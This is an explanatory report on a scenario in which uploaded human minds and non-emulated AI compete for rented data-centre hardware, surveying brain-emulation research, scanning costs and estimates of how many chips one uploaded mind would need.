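# Uploaded human minds and brute-force AI competing for computing hardware: the scenario and its assumptions

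## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer program that behaves as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other animal. Uploaded minds would need chips, memory and electricity to run, as do today's AI systems, which engineers build without copying anyone's brain. The scenario is a future in which both exist and compete for the same hardware.

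*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on whether uploading could make advanced AI safer, gives a central estimate of 20,000 H100-equivalents for one uploaded mind running at about human speed. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and is used to compare hardware of all makes. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which cost about $35 billion and has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. It could run 35 uploaded minds, at a construction cost of $1 billion each, or between 44,000 and 88,000 copies of a leading AI model, at the memo's figure of 8 to 16 chips per copy. The estimate for an uploaded mind is rough, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain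 the detailed working. Even at the low end of that range, New Carlisle could run only 70 uploaded minds.

Now suppose the owner rents the site out by the hour. At the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour, a block of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. An uploaded person, or an employer or relative, has to pay that sum. They are bidding against a company that would run 1,250 to 2,500 AI copies on the same block and sell the work, and the higher bidder gets the chips. An uploaded person who is outbid stops running. Their file may survive in storage and be restarted years later, but they don't think in the meantime.

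AI developers already compete for rented computing hardware, but there are no uploaded people yet to compete with them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of that hardware and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

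### How an emulation would work

Robin Hanson, the economist who has written most about a society of uploaded minds, compares uploading to moving an old program onto a new computer. He described two ways of doing this to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Using an emulator doesn't require understanding the program, and uploading would apply the same method to a brain.

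The scenario starts with a scan that destroys the brain. After death, technicians chemically fix the brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. For a human brain, the finished map would have to cover 86 billion neurons and some 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another.

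To simulate a brain from the map, researchers also need rules for how each type of neuron responds to the signals that reach it, and for how synapses strengthen, weaken, form and vanish with experience. A program with only the first set of rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. The 2026 memo treats the second set as the project's critical uncertainty. With the map and both sets of rules, a program can compute the state of every neuron from the signals it has just received, in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. A simulated body or a robot provides sensory input and carries out the movements.

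In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that gets a brain's outputs right by reproducing the chain of causes inside that brain, down to some "chosen level of biophysical detail". They call a model that matches the outputs some other way a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely invent one, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters to the competition for hardware because a program that can skip the internal dynamics could be much smaller and cheaper to run. Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs, and the hardware cost depends on it.

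### What "brute force" means

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It evaluated 200 million positions a second. Kasparov could examine about three, according to the American Physical Society. IBM's history *Deep Blue* credits the machine's strength to "brute force computing power", but the engineers also hired grandmasters, improved the endgame databases and wrote a better function for scoring positions.

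Other chess programmers had used the same phrase as a complaint. Sutton (2019), a computer scientist, recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs said brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy or the way people played. Sutton thinks they drew the wrong lesson. General methods that could use more computation overtook methods built on human knowledge in chess, and later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says two such methods, search (which Deep Blue used) and learning, seem to scale without limit.

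Today's large models rely on learning. The largest training run whose size Epoch AI knows is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations. Deep Blue, at 11.38 billion operations a second, would have needed around 1.4 billion years to do that many. Since 2020, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

Brute-force AI is AI that was not copied from a brain and that gets its ability mainly from large amounts of computation in data centres. Despite the name, it does not necessarily use more hardware than an uploaded mind. By the memo's estimates, one uploaded mind needs over a thousand times as many chips as one copy of a leading model. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame, without feathers. A brain emulation has to reproduce the brain's equivalent of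 feathers, including any features that the task doesn't need.

### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec came closest to the scenario in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), which imagines a distant future where most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. AI programs live there "side by side with downloaded human minds", and all of them make a living in something like a free market, selling their work and buying memory space and computing cycles. Some improve the hardware, while others broker deals, run banks or make art. Those that earn less than they need "eventually shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures". Uploaded people pay for their computation on the same terms as everyone else, and Moravec expects them to do badly.

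Moravec argues that an uploaded mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, because a person in a sensory deprivation tank starts to hallucinate after about twelve hours. The mind would also have to deal with the network through familiar images, with data shown as books and accounts as gold coins. Moravec guesses that the body and surroundings, which an AI would not need, might take a thousand times as much storage as the brain itself. In newer estimates, the burden comes from the brain. The 2026 memo's figure of 20,000 chips is based on the memory that the brain's synapses take up. This burden would be harder to reduce, because an uploaded mind could give up a simulated house more easily than its synapses.

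Moravec describes a market but does not work out the wages or rents it would settle at. Hanson supplied the economics in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He guesses that intelligence is extremely hard to design. If so, computers as powerful as a brain will arrive before anyone knows how to program them to think, and "porting" a brain will be the quickest route to human-level software. Most of the consequences follow from copying. Copying an uploaded contract lawyer produces a second trained lawyer for the price of another computer. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs to live on, somebody will make or finance another, and wages will fall towards the lowest that any capable upload will accept.

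AI plays almost no part in Hanson's account until the end. He writes that human-level AI may eventually arrive "at competitive hardware costs", which would end the upload era, and that it is particularly hard to project beyond that. The scenario in this report begins at about that point.

Hanson (2016) turned the essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, with a revised edition in 2018. "Em" is Hanson's word for an emulation. The book assumes that engineers can emulate brains, copy the result and run it faster or slower at a cost roughly proportional to speed, but still understand brains too poorly to redesign an em beyond a few tweaks. It also assumes competitive markets and light regulation. Hanson then applies standard economics and engineering to these assumptions. Ems displace humans in most jobs, and almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware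 and utilities. The world economy may double every few weeks. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins, and the whole era might last a year or two of calendar time. In the interview with Horgan, Hanson said the scenario had at least a one percent chance of happening.

The book also depends on ems being, as Hanson told Klein in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, "the first kind of cheap human level AI". It assumes that every other kind of AI will be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrive, so em labour will stay in high demand for a substantial period. In a 2016 *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander explained where this assumption came from. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, and he concluded that the rest would probably take at least 400 years. Alexander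 objected that researchers in formal surveys generally expected human-level AI in under 50 years, sooner than the century or so that Hanson allowed for ems. Events since then have favoured Alexander on this point, as AI has advanced far faster than Hanson's experts implied and nobody has produced a faithful emulation of even a roundworm.

The present scenario drops the premise that other AI is weak. Under that premise, ems bid for hardware mainly against other ems, so rent cannot stay above what ems earn. Once AI can do the same work, rent also depends on what AI earns from a chip, and ems may not earn enough to pay it. The scenario also has ems and AI competing for the same hardware, whereas Hanson expects ems to run on hardware specialised for emulation, which an AI company might have little reason to rent.

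The 2026 memo comes closest of the recent work to a direct comparison, and concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. But its author asked whether uploading could help during the arrival of advanced AI, and set aside the role of uploaded people in the longer run. None of these authors laid out the whole scenario, which combines Moravec's market, Hanson's economics and the cost estimates of 2025 and 2026, and depends on five assumptions.

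1. Uploaded minds and AI able to do most human work exist at the same time. Hanson's book puts uploads first by a wide margin. The memo puts AI first, with uploads at least a year or so behind even if advanced AI helps to build them.

2. Both can run on the same hardware. The graphics chips that AI companies rent will run a brain model too, though not equally well, because brain simulation cannot use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic for AI.

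3. Hardware is scarce, so that a chip running one mind is a chip some other mind has to do without. If supply outran demand for long enough, rent could fall until a person who needs 20,000 chips could afford them.

4. Each kind of mind has a certain cost in hardware and runs at a certain speed. What matters for the bidding is how much useful work each delivers per chip per hour. The thousandfold gap in chips per copy does not settle that alone, since one copy of a model and one person may get through very different amounts of work in an hour.

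5. Hardware goes to the highest bidder, and courts enforce property rights and contracts. Nobody seizes the machines, and no government sets some aside for people. The highest bidder need not be the most productive one, however. An uploaded person with a large enough fortune could outbid an AI company for as long as the money lasted.

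## Would uploaded minds and powerful AI exist at the same time?

AI able to do most human work will very probably arrive before the first uploaded person. The two could still coexist, but uploaded people would enter a hardware market that AI companies already dominated. How much later uploading would arrive depends on how far brain emulation has progressed and how much of the remaining work could be sped up by better AI.

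### What the worm and fly models can do

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Forty years later, the best simulation of the whole animal is a program called BAAIWorm, according to the 2026 memo on emulation and AI. It reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it cannot learn because its synapses have fixed strengths, and it is not a copy of any individual worm.

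Simulating fruit flies has gone better. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron in the model works the same way, adding up incoming signals while the total slowly leaks away, and firing when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the sending neuron is predicted to release determines whether it excites or inhibits the other. Although the model is crude, it predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

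In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body. The company's video shows the simulated fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent "behavior accuracy", but did not explain how the company calculated that figure.

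Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came two days later and was more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, and the program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. The leg movements come from separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate walking flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect turning or speed. Signals from the simulated eyes reach the brain model but barely influence what the fly does. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

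Trained controllers make such demonstrations hard to interpret. Another group connected a *worm's* wiring to a simulated fly body through a decoder that had learned to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, cite that case and avoid the problem by training nothing. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a newer map covering both brain and nerve cord, and left every setting at the value Shiu's group had published. Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body. The rules compute, among other things, which side a smell is stronger on, but the network's output determines whether the fly turns towards it or away.

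This fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in nine arenas full of obstacles. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, it reached 18 percent. The measured wiring clearly helps, though the task is narrow and the rules do part of the steering.

Neither Shiu's model nor Eon's fly can learn. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories, because its neuron model has no rules for changing synapses. Minnick and colleagues added one such rule by hand, so that a punishment signal weakened the synapses where real flies store memories of smells. All 20 simulated flies reached the source of the smell before training, and none did afterwards.

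But simulated flies that received the punishment without the smell also learned to avoid the smell, so they had not linked the two. About two thirds of the cells that should encode smells were firing whether or not an odour was present, while in a living fly only 5 to 10 percent respond to an odour. The researchers had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value before the simulated flies made the association. They knew what to aim for only because other biologists had recorded from living flies, and no comparable recordings exist for a human brain.

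More computing power would not have fixed this, since the design in *FPGAFly* (2026) runs a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reconfigurable chip.

### Scanning a human brain

The map that *FPGAFly* uses, published in September 2026, covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the proofreading at 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1 percent of the 124.2 million synaptic connections have both ends on neurons that somebody has checked.

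Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

Most of that money pays for tracing and checking, which AI is likely to take over. Experts working on one cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, which is too long to do by hand. The physical work is harder to avoid. By the memo's estimate, imaging a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and $100 billion.

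A cheaper method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times, making synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. It can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot do. If engineers combined the best sample preparation with the fastest existing optics, 16,000 microscopes might complete a scan in a year at a cost of about $4 billion, with one or two thousand laboratory workers handling 1.2 million blocks of tissue. Nobody has that many microscopes, but the instruments are fairly simple, and four times as many would finish in three months.

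### Finding the rules

Nobody can put a comparable price on working out the rules that neurons follow, because nobody knows how much there is to measure. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the basic equations for that are decades old. Lasting changes to synapses take minutes to weeks. The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it involves and the less anyone knows about it. Researchers have to look at a synapse at least twice to see how it changes, but the microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue the first time.

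Even the fast behaviour does not follow from the wiring map alone. In Minnick and colleagues' network, the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, failed to activate the muscle neuron it controls. Electrical junctions help connect the two neurons in a living fly, but the map includes only chemical synapses. The researchers could repair the circuit because biologists had already studied it, whereas a map of a human brain would have similar omissions in circuits that nobody has studied.

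*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes to solve the problem with machine learning. A "compiler" would predict the electrical properties of each synapse and stretch of neuron from an image of brain tissue with its molecules labelled. To train it, researchers would need to record from living tissue while disturbing it in controlled ways, then image the same tissue. They would have to repeat this for hundreds of classes of synapse, and nobody has such a dataset.

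One large advantage of the plan is that the training data need to cover only the components, so a working compiler could be applied to a whole brain that no one had ever recorded from. Kording and colleagues suggest trying the retina first, since its input is light and its cell types are familiar. They concede that if the approach failed there, the whole programme would fail.

Errors in the slow rules might do the most damage. Patients who lose large pieces of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes can alter memory or mood. Sedatives called benzodiazepines, for example, make it harder to form memories. According to the memo, this suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules would resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a changed personality and different ways of learning. Such faults could take months to show.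 An altered upload would need as many chips as a faithful copy, so it would still compete for hardware unless it was too confused to earn or own anything.

### How long after AI would uploads arrive?

Part of the memo's case for AI coming first is that brain emulation has few people and little money. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world who work directly on it. The memo's guess for its funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

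The memo then supposes that AI of human-level generality exists and sets to work on emulation. The AI would quickly solve software problems such as tracing neurons, but the biological steps would still be slow. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing a brain chemically takes several weeks. The steps also have to happen largely in order. Researchers need at least provisional rules before they can learn anything from a trial on a mouse, and a successful mouse trial before they risk destroying a human brain. With about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, the sequence might take six months, but the memo considers more than a year realistic.

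That lag is short compared with most forecasts for emulation, but forecasts for AI have shortened too. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters in the update all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If AI began beating top experts at virtually all tasks at the end of 2027, the first uploaded person could follow in mid-2028 on the memo's most optimistic schedule, and in 2029 or later on its realistic one.

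Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a much longer wait. In October 2025 their estimate in answer to Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulation, has given a median of 2064 for the technology, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

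Part of the disagreement is about what people will choose to do. The memo's figure is the time needed if somebody spends billions of dollars and gives the project priority. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, employers have little reason to pay for uploads. The remaining buyers would be people who want uploading for its own sake, such as the dying, or governments that want uploads of particular people they trust. The gap between AI and uploads could therefore be a year or several decades, even if both sets of forecasters are right about the technology.

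### Hanson's bet on emulations

Robin Hanson expected the opposite order. He has bet money against Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that ems will come before "de novo AGI", meaning human-level AI not copied from a brain. In 2024, the 71 Metaculus users who had answered Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on a broader Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

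An earlier bet between Hanson and Joshua Fox fits the contest for hardware well because its outcome depends on who controls the computers. The bet is settled when artificial minds of at least human level first routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. If emulations or AI closely based on them control most of the artificial minds' computing power at that point, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 is then worth. Otherwise, Hanson pays Fox the same amount.

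Hanson argued that uploaded minds should have a strong advantage over minds that engineers had to build piece by piece, because uploads would inherit all the detail of a human mind at once. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated a great deal of detail that fits their surroundings. People usually adapt such systems rather than replace them, because starting from scratch means reinventing that detail. The human mind is among the most intricate examples, and the whole economy has grown up around its habits.

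Hanson's argument explains why hand-written AI made slow progress, but it leaves out another way to inherit the detail. Language models learn an enormous amount of human knowledge and habit from text, without brain scans. They miss some of what an upload would carry, such as skills and memories that the original person never wrote down. But AI developers have not had to recreate the contents of the human mind from nothing, as Hanson's argument assumes they must. His side of both bets looks very likely to lose. Eon now lists him among its advisers.

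### Could emulation research bring AI sooner?

Some critics think that work on emulation makes AI more likely to come first. Copying a person requires many separate pieces of knowledge, and scientists will obtain the easy ones years before the hard ones. They will then have models of parts of the brain, perhaps including some of the ways it learns. An AI company could combine a useful learning rule with its own methods without knowing how to copy a person's memories.

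Emulation developers may also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge of the biology by training a neural network to do the missing part's job. It is easier to train for usefulness than for resemblance to a particular person, so the result might behave like that person for half a minute and then drift, while becoming steadily more capable. A Stanford project plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), although the project's feasibility is in doubt.

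Andregg lists the discovery of "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as one of three uses of emulation, along with medicine and uploading. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) already uses the fly's connectome as the architecture of a controller for a simulated body.

But a better way to make a simulated fly walk is still far from a better language model. The memo roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, since neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. AI is already so close to human ability that brain research could not save much time. The critics' argument would matter more if AI stalled for decades and developers were short of ideas. In that case, a serious attempt to produce uploads first might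 supply the missing ideas and restart AI progress before anyone was uploaded.

### When the competition would begin

**Uploads come first** in Hanson's book. For that to happen now, AI progress would have to stall well short of human ability for a long time. Even then, uploads might take decades. Traders in *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small play-money market, put the chance at 38 percent. Uploads would still compete with AI for chips from the start, because AI companies already rent millions of them for models that cannot yet do most human work. Competition would be milder than in the full scenario, because owners of weaker AI can afford to pay less for a chip.

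**If AI comes first**, the competition begins when somebody starts the first upload. By then, AI companies would have had at least a year, and possibly decades, to sign leases, buy power and build data centres around their own needs. Uploaded people could not support themselves at first by doing work that AI cannot yet do, so they would have to rely on savings, property acquired before the scan, or someone who particularly wanted a human. If nobody pays for uploading once AI exists, there is no competition.

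**Near-simultaneous arrival.** AI progress could slow just as it reached human level, or a government could halt it there while emulation caught up. Uploads and AI would then bid for hardware before either had secured control of it, and an early upload might earn enough to buy some chips outright. Partial emulations could also combine the two, producing minds that are partly copied and partly invented. Hanson and Fox foresaw that these would be hard to classify, so they agreed to ask whether the winning minds were closer to a map of one particular person's brain cells or to the general algorithms found in AI journals. A mind between these two might need far fewer chips than a full emulation, and it could compete with uploaded people as well as with AI.

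## How much hardware would an uploaded mind need?

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects other people's estimates of the computing power that a human brain requires, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of computing speed. An H100 chip performs about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain simulation can use. The lowest estimate would therefore take up a small part of one chip, and the highest would need over a hundred trillion chips. The estimates differ so much because they describe programs with different amounts of biological detail, and each extra layer of detail multiplies the computation required.

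### The cost of each level of detail

In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. A program that groups neurons into populations would need 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that follows every neuron and connection would need 10^18. Dividing the neurons into short compartments and calculating the voltage in each raises the figure to 10^22. Adding the chemistry inside the compartments raises it to 10^25, and also tracking where the proteins are raises it to 10^30. They got these totals by multiplying a few assumed quantities, which for the 10^22 level were 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment in each time step, and 10,000 steps a second.

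According to AI Impacts, the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s the most plausible levels. The competition over hardware would be very different at each level. At 10^18 FLOP/s, an uploaded mind would take about 15,000 H100s. At 10^22, it would take about 150 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the world's stock at about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If a faithful copy required that much detail, not even one uploaded mind could run today, even if AI companies used none of the hardware.

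Memory requirements rise more slowly than computing requirements at first. Simulating compartments within neurons instead of whole neurons multiplies the roadmap's computing estimate by ten thousand, but raises its memory estimate only from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes, because both memory figures depend mostly on the number of synapses.

There are reasons to hope that the levels of simulation that need less computing are enough. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites a neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that needs 13 operations per millisecond of simulated time, compared with 1,200 for the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Physics also gives some reason to doubt that the highest levels are needed. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts,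 can erase only about 10^22 bits a second. A program running at 10^25 FLOP/s would do far more computing than the brain could be doing.

Izhikevich's model treats a neuron as a single point, so it leaves out the branches, which in a real neuron can combine signals before they reach the cell body. Researchers could find out whether this matters by building models with and without branches for a small animal and comparing them with its brain activity. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

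### From neurons and synapses to a total

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases of their own. The one that needs less computation uses neurons as simple as those in Shiu's fly model, and a synapse gives the same brief response every time. The other, which they call "moderately complex", divides each neuron into five compartments that obey the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Its synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use.

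The program updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. For the moderately complex case, the sums are:

- **Neurons:** 86 billion × 345 operations × 10,000 steps = 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s
- **Synapses:** 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 steps = 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s

Updating a synapse takes little computation, but a human brain has about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so synapses account for 98 percent of the total computation.

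Even this case leaves out long-term learning, hormones and glia (the brain's other main type of cell). Zanichelli and colleagues add that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

### From operations to chips

A simulation that needs 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 H100s, at 67 trillion FLOP/s each. Zanichelli and colleagues think xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they wrote, could run it because the cluster can theoretically exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. But that speed comes from the chips' tensor cores, which brain simulation cannot use.

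Appendix A.6 of the memo extends the calculation. Claude wrote most of the appendices, so their steps need checking. The first problem is that the chips could not fetch data fast enough to keep their arithmetic circuits busy. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, and the program has to read all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second, or 27 billion gigabytes a second in total. An H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so the reading alone would occupy 9 million chips, or 900,000 if careful programming cut the traffic tenfold.

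Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9 percent of updates no signal has reached the synapse. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Between signals, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can calculate its present value directly instead of computing thousands of steps. This takes about 100 operations per signal, so at one signal a second a synapse needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

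The memo estimates an overall saving of 10 to 50 times, rather than 800. Voltages inside the neurons change continuously, so the 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s for neurons remains and now makes up most of the total. Each neuron's signal also has to reach some 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, which graphics chips handle badly, and nobody has published measurements for networks spread over tens of thousands of chips. The memo also doubles the arithmetic to allow for long-term learning, but offsets this by using 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 32-bit ones. The resulting requirement is between 3×10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

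For the central case, the appendix converts this into about 5,000 H100s. It seems to count the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, once in the number of operations and once in the speed of the chip, so 9,000 would be more accurate. This does not affect the final figure, because storing the synapses' data takes more chips than doing the arithmetic. An event-driven program rarely reads the data for any given synapse, but it has to keep the data for all of them in memory. With the extra data for long-term learning, each synapse takes up 32 bytes, and the whole brain takes up about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

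| What the program stores | Memory | H100s at 80 GB each | The memo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, in 32-bit numbers | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | about 60,000 |
| Every synapse, mostly in 16-bit numbers | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 (high) |
| A little over half of the synapses | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 (central) |
| Under a third of the synapses | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 (low) |

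### How far to trust the figure of 20,000

The memo's main text gives figures of 3 to 5 petabytes of data and 10,000 to 40,000 chips. These are inconsistent, since 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The text adds that pruning, or deleting weak synapses, could reduce the number of chips, but according to the appendix, the central and low figures already include pruning.

The appendix suggests deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent of synapses, but notes that nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. AI developers also prune their networks, but they can then retrain them and test them on their intended tasks. An uploaded person is harder to test, because a weak synapse might belong to a memory that the person recalls once in ten years, or be one that later learning would have strengthened.

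The memo also estimates that a brain scan has to record about 100 bits per synapse. At that rate, the wiring alone takes up 2.1 petabytes, while the 20,000 H100s in the central estimate hold only 1.6 petabytes. That is too little for a complete map of the person's brain, let alone for what the synapses are doing at the moment. Without pruning, 40,000 to 60,000 chips is a fairer range. The New Carlisle data centre could then run between 11 and 17 uploaded minds instead of 35.

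The requirement could be higher still. The appendix says that reading speed stops being a limit once the program is event-driven, but this assumes neurons fire once a second on average. By the appendix's figures, each signal makes the chip move 64 bytes, and chips reach only 10 to 30 percent of their top speed on scattered data. At that firing rate, reading would need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, which is below the unpruned memory requirement. If neurons fired three times a second, which the appendix calls a more conservative average, reading would need 36,000 to 109,000. The true average is probably not much higher than that, because Sandberg cites a calculation that firing more than 3.1 times a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

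If each neuron had to be modeled in more detail, with 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons' share of the arithmetic would rise a hundredfold, to 3×10^19 FLOP/s. Event-driven programming cannot reduce this share, so one mind would need about 230,000 H100s.

The closest thing to a practical test was a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons, which researchers at Fudan University ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips, according to Asimov Press. Even with simplified neurons, it ran about 120 times slower than real time.

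Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. About 12,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold 3.5 petabytes. The saving is smaller when counted in H100-equivalents, which measure computing speed, because each of these faster chips counts as more than one. Memory has also grown much more slowly than speed over the long run. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer that is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times the memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would be just enough for one uploaded mind without compression.

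### Matching a brain's abilities

A much lower number often comes up in discussions of brains and computers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Carlsmith gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21. A single H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at its tensor cores' theoretical peak. The memo's emulation needs several hundred times that, even after all the savings.

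Both estimates could be right, because they are about different things. Carlsmith estimates how much computing would suffice given the right software, which might work nothing like a brain and could be very hard to write. His estimate also assumes enough memory, whereas memory determines the size of the memo's emulation.

An example from Sandberg shows how much more computation an emulated mind can need than a program that does the same task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A program that only has to produce the sorted list can use the computer's method, but an emulation has to calculate billions of neurons firing while the person works through the list, even when they get bored or lose their place.

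A program could draft contracts as well as a particular lawyer does without knowing the names of the lawyer's children, but a copy of the lawyer would have to know them. As far as anyone can tell, that knowledge is in the synapses. Carlsmith's figure is therefore a better guide to how much hardware AI might need than to how much an uploaded person would need.

### Distilling a person

Carlsmith's figure suggests that the brain uses far more machinery than its abilities require, so perhaps engineers could shrink an emulation after making it. AI developers already do something similar called distillation, in which they train a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". To make a distilled emulation, engineers would run the full emulation, record what it did in many situations, and train a smaller network to do the same.

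How well distillation would work depends on what data the student network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could replace each region with a small network trained on the spikes going in and out, and even a short run of the emulation would produce a huge amount of data. If they could use only what the person says and does, they would get orders of magnitude less. The memo's author guesses that distilling the next few seconds of a person's behaviour would take fairly few resources compared with creating the emulation, but is much less confident about months or years.

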